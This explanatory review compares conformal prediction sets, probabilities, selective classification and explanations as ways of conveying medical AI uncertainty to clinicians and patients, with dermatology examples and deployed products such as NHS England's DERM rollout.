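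*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the labels that several experts gave to the same images of cervical cells. The study tested three conformal methods on three networks. The sets reliably contained the true class, but they often included unlikely classes as well. A doctor who read such a set as a colleague's shortlist would take some of the unlikely classes too seriously.

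Experts can also disagree with the definition of a correct answer. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, studied conformal sets of AI-written reports instead of diagnoses. Such a set should contain at least one acceptable report at the chosen rate. Earlier work had used a program called CheXbert to decide which reports were acceptable by comparing their findings with those in the radiologist's original report.

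Radiologists checked 970 AI reports on 97 chest X-ray studies against the images and accepted 39.4% of the reports. CheXbert's scores were no higher for the studies whose reports the radiologists tended to accept. One reason is that CheXbert counts a missed collapsed lung and an invented minor bone change as one error each. Another is that it treats the original report as correct, although the radiologists also rejected 30 of the 97 originals.

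Kontogeorgis and colleagues therefore warn that a conformal guarantee covers the chosen definition of error and does not automatically make a system clinically safe. This also applies to skin diagnoses, because ordinary coverage weighs a set that misses a melanoma the same as one that misses a harmless keratosis.

### What a doctor can do with a probability

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, use decision theory to ask how much a prediction set is worth to someone who must act. If $L(a,y)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ when the true diagnosis is $y$, a rational doctor chooses the action with the lowest expected loss:

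$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,L(a,y).$$

If the probabilities are correct and the doctor knows nothing beyond what the network used, the probabilities are all the doctor needs for this calculation. A doctor with different priorities can use the same probabilities with different losses. A conformal set leaves out the probabilities, so there is no single best way to use it.

The costs that two dermatologists assigned for Li and Yu's modelled actions make a useful example. Suppose a lesion must be either a naevus or a melanoma. Routine follow-up then has a cost of 0 for a naevus and 10 for a melanoma, while a biopsy has costs of 3 and 1. Combining the costs of all four actions with the probability of melanoma gives these choices:

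| Probability of melanoma | Action with the lowest expected cost |
|---|---|
| Below 14% | Routine follow-up |
| 14% to 40% | Dermatology referral |
| 40% to 75% | Biopsy |
| Above 75% | Urgent specialist care |

The set "naevus, melanoma" could belong to a lesion in any of these rows. A doctor could learn from past cases that, say, 20% of lesions with this set were melanomas, and refer all such patients to a dermatologist. That would be the best policy for someone who sees only the sets, but patients with a 5% risk would be referred needlessly and those with a 60% risk would wait longer for a biopsy.

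A conformal set also adds no information for a rational doctor who already has the network's probabilities, because the program normally computes the set from those probabilities and a fixed threshold. The calibration images do add information about how often the network is wrong, but a program could instead use them to correct the probabilities, as temperature scaling does.

Probabilities are also easier than sets to combine with what the doctor knows about the patient, because a set gives no starting figure to update. Suppose the network gives a lesion a 10% chance of being a melanoma, and the patient says that it has grown. If growth is four times as common for melanomas as for naevi that look like this one, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9 and the probability to 31%. In the table above, the best action then changes from follow-up to referral.

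All of this assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed to calibrate the whole list of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of diagnoses. They also point out that a doctor who trusts a probability over better information from the patient can make a worse decision, even if the probability is calibrated.

A coverage guarantee is also easy to misread. A doctor told that the sets have 90% coverage may conclude that the set on the screen has a 90% chance of containing the diagnosis, but coverage can be much lower for the longer sets, as in the invented test of 1,000 lesions. Some applied papers make a similar mistake when they describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

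### The case for a list

Doctors have limited time and don't calculate expected losses for every patient. Hullman and colleagues describe a telehealth doctor who has a few minutes to assess a photograph of a skin condition. The diagnoses that come to mind may depend on which patients the doctor has seen recently. A short list of possible diagnoses could include one the doctor would otherwise have missed and spare the doctor from considering dozens of others.

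People use prediction sets in different ways. In Zhang and colleagues' study, some participants chose an answer and then checked whether the set contained it, while others started from the set and looked for the best match. The clinicians Lu and colleagues interviewed wanted to use the sets to rule dangerous conditions in or out.

A set can also show which test to do next. Hu and colleagues describe a breast cancer patient whose set contained an indeterminate category and two subtypes that differ in HER2, a protein that some cancer treatments target. A doctor could see from this set that the patient's HER2 status was unresolved and needed further testing before treatment. A single answer would have hidden this, although a list of probabilities would have shown it too.

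*Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* makes a similar case for lung cancer. If a set contains both "will respond" and "will not respond", the measurements taken so far are not enough to decide between them. The study recommends monitoring such a patient more closely or running more tests, and not changing treatment based on the set alone.

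Sets also suit a doctor who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes. Hullman and colleagues cite a theorem that decision-makers who know only the set and its coverage get the best guaranteed result by choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss among the diagnoses in the set. With the dermatologists' loss values, that action is a biopsy for the set "naevus, melanoma", as in HC-ROCP.

But the rule selects a biopsy however small the risk of melanoma. At a 5% risk, a biopsy has an expected loss of 2.9, compared with 0.5 for follow-up. A clinic that followed the rule would remove many harmless moles unless its prediction sets excluded melanoma whenever the risk was low.

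Doctors usually have a sense of which condition in a differential diagnosis is most likely and which would be most dangerous to miss. A plain conformal set shows neither. A program can easily show which is most likely by printing a probability next to each diagnosis, and the lung cancer study's prototype does display probabilities. Zhang and colleagues listed the labels in their sets in order of confidence but left out the probabilities, so they did not test how well people do with both the set and the probabilities.

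### When the program withholds its answer

Selective classification hides a model's unreliable answers, so doctors don't have to interpret its uncertainty. Estimates of its benefit, such as Mobiny and colleagues' estimate of team accuracy, often assume that when an answer is hidden, doctors decide as they would have without AI.

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. The clinicians read the records of patients with acute respiratory failure, judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and chose treatments. Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and six with it. For a random half of the clinicians, the program hid its least reliable predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

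The researchers picked the hidden predictions by hand, and the model was right on only about 10% of them. For these diagnoses, clinicians were 66% accurate without AI, 56% accurate when they saw the predictions, and 64% accurate when the program hid them. Hiding the predictions thus avoided most of the drop in accuracy, although each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

However, clinicians who saw the message made different mistakes than with no AI. They missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more needed treatments, but gave fewer unnecessary treatments. They may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that the patient did not have the disease.

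The same reaction would be dangerous in a skin clinic, because the lesions a program leaves unclassified are likely to include many of the cancers that are hard for it to identify. A real program would also be worse at selecting which answers to withhold than researchers who already know the diagnoses. Clinics that adopt selective classification should therefore count the melanomas that doctors miss after the program defers, as well as the program's errors.

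### Suggested conditions, confidence and explanations

AI advice can help people who are not skin specialists. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a randomised trial in which non-expert physicians diagnosed 53.9% of skin tumours correctly with AI help, compared with 43.8% without it. That comparison measures the effect of the advice as a whole, so it can't show whether seeing the uncertainty helps.

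A much larger trial in *JAMA Dermatology* tested lists of suggested conditions on the public. According to Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026), 2,345 Americans who had recently looked up a skin problem each assessed five cases from photographs and short histories. They used ordinary web tools, an app with suggestions from an AI model, or the same app with suggestions from dermatologists.

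| Help available | Named a condition | Diagnosis correct | Next step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web tools | 41.2% | 7.9% | 60.1% |
| App with AI suggestions | 62.3% | 22.8% | No significant gain |
| App with dermatologists' suggestions | 61.8% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

The two versions of the app made people equally willing to name a condition, but the better list made them right much more often. This suggests that many could not tell how good the suggestions were. Even the dermatologists' suggestions improved decisions about what to do next by only three percentage points. A list of names may do little for patients unless it also shows which conditions need a doctor.

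An MIT-led study, described by Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, tested confidence levels and explanations on skin images. Primary care providers gave differential diagnoses, while non-experts judged whether moles were cancerous. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence level. Others also saw similar images, a heat map of the important regions, or an explanation written by a language model.

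The clinicians did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation, and wrong advice did not mislead them. The non-experts also improved, but mainly because they deferred to a model that was usually right. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy more than correct ones raised it. People deferred more if they saw the explanation before making their own diagnosis, and those who did worst without AI deferred most. The researchers suggest asking users for their own diagnosis first and only then showing other possibilities, which a prediction set could supply.

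This study does not show that the confidence level itself helped the clinicians, because it had no comparison group who saw the same prediction without it. Explanations can also help experts in some cases. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and naevi, and their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with detailed explanations than with plain AI advice. Those explanations used features that dermatologists already look for, which may be why they worked better, but the experts and the tasks also differed between the two studies.

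In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 91% rated accuracy and other performance figures as essential or highly important for trusting AI. Only about a quarter were willing to trust it to diagnose skin cancer.

Knowing an AI system's overall accuracy may not help clinicians decide about a particular patient. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of describing an AI system's performance in a controlled study of 272 participants. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but describing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the system was confident but wrong. Participants did not report understanding the system any better, so asking doctors whether they find such information useful may not show whether it improves their decisions.

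This result matters for conformal prediction because marginal coverage is also an average over all patients. Telling clinicians that "these sets contain the diagnosis 90% of the time" may help them decide as little as telling them the overall accuracy. It might be more useful to tell them that six of the last 50 lesions like this one that the network called harmless were melanomas. The clinic would need enough labelled cases of each kind to make such statements.

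### Skin products already in use

In October 2026, NHS England began introducing DERM, a skin cancer program from the London company Skin Analytics, in all 18 hospital trusts in its South East region. DERM analyses images of lesions that doctors have referred as possible cancers (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). If it classifies a lesion as benign, the NHS can discharge the patient without a dermatologist looking at the lesion. Patients with higher-risk lesions go on to a specialist.

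The company says DERM is the only AI with a Class III CE mark for autonomous use. Class III is Europe's highest risk class for medical devices. When DERM is used autonomously, no doctor weighs the uncertainty about a discharged patient. Whoever sets the program's cutoff decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, much as in conformal triage. Stanciuc's article does not describe a conformal method or any display of uncertainty, however.

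In Skin Analytics' own monitoring data, 99.5% of DERM's decisions to rule out cancer were correct, and DERM found about 98% of cancers. These figures are consistent with the company's highest estimate, that the NHS could discharge up to 40% of urgent referrals early. The company counts more than 25,000 cancers among more than 250,000 patients, or about 100 per 1,000. At a detection rate of 98%, DERM would miss about two cancers per 1,000 patients. If those two are 0.5% of the patients it clears, it clears about 400 per 1,000, or 40%.

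These averages depend on the mix of patients. If cancer became twice as common among the referrals and DERM still recognised cancers and harmless lesions as well as before, the accuracy of its discharges would fall to just under 99%. Missed cancers are also hard to count, because a patient whose lesion looks harmless usually leaves without a biopsy. Dermatologists miss cancers too. An analysis written for an NHS programme found that they were right 98.9% of the time when they ruled out melanoma in person, compared with 99.8% for DERM at a similar rate of disease.

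ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) describes a Northwestern Medicine study, published on 1 December, that tested ten home-use apps on photographs from nearly 200 patients. None met the accuracy benchmarks for both recognising suspicious lesions and ruling out harmless ones. Angela Lamb, a dermatologist not involved in the study, said that one app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas.

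Twenty cases is a small sample, but missing all of them is strong evidence that the app recognises few melanomas. If it could recognise even 14% of them, the chance of missing 20 in a row would be only about 5%. Adding a confidence value would help only if the value were lower for the melanomas the app missed, and the ABC News report does not mention whether any of the apps showed one. The MIT-led study suggests another risk for home users, because the people who were worst at judging moles on their own were the most likely to accept whatever answer the AI gave.
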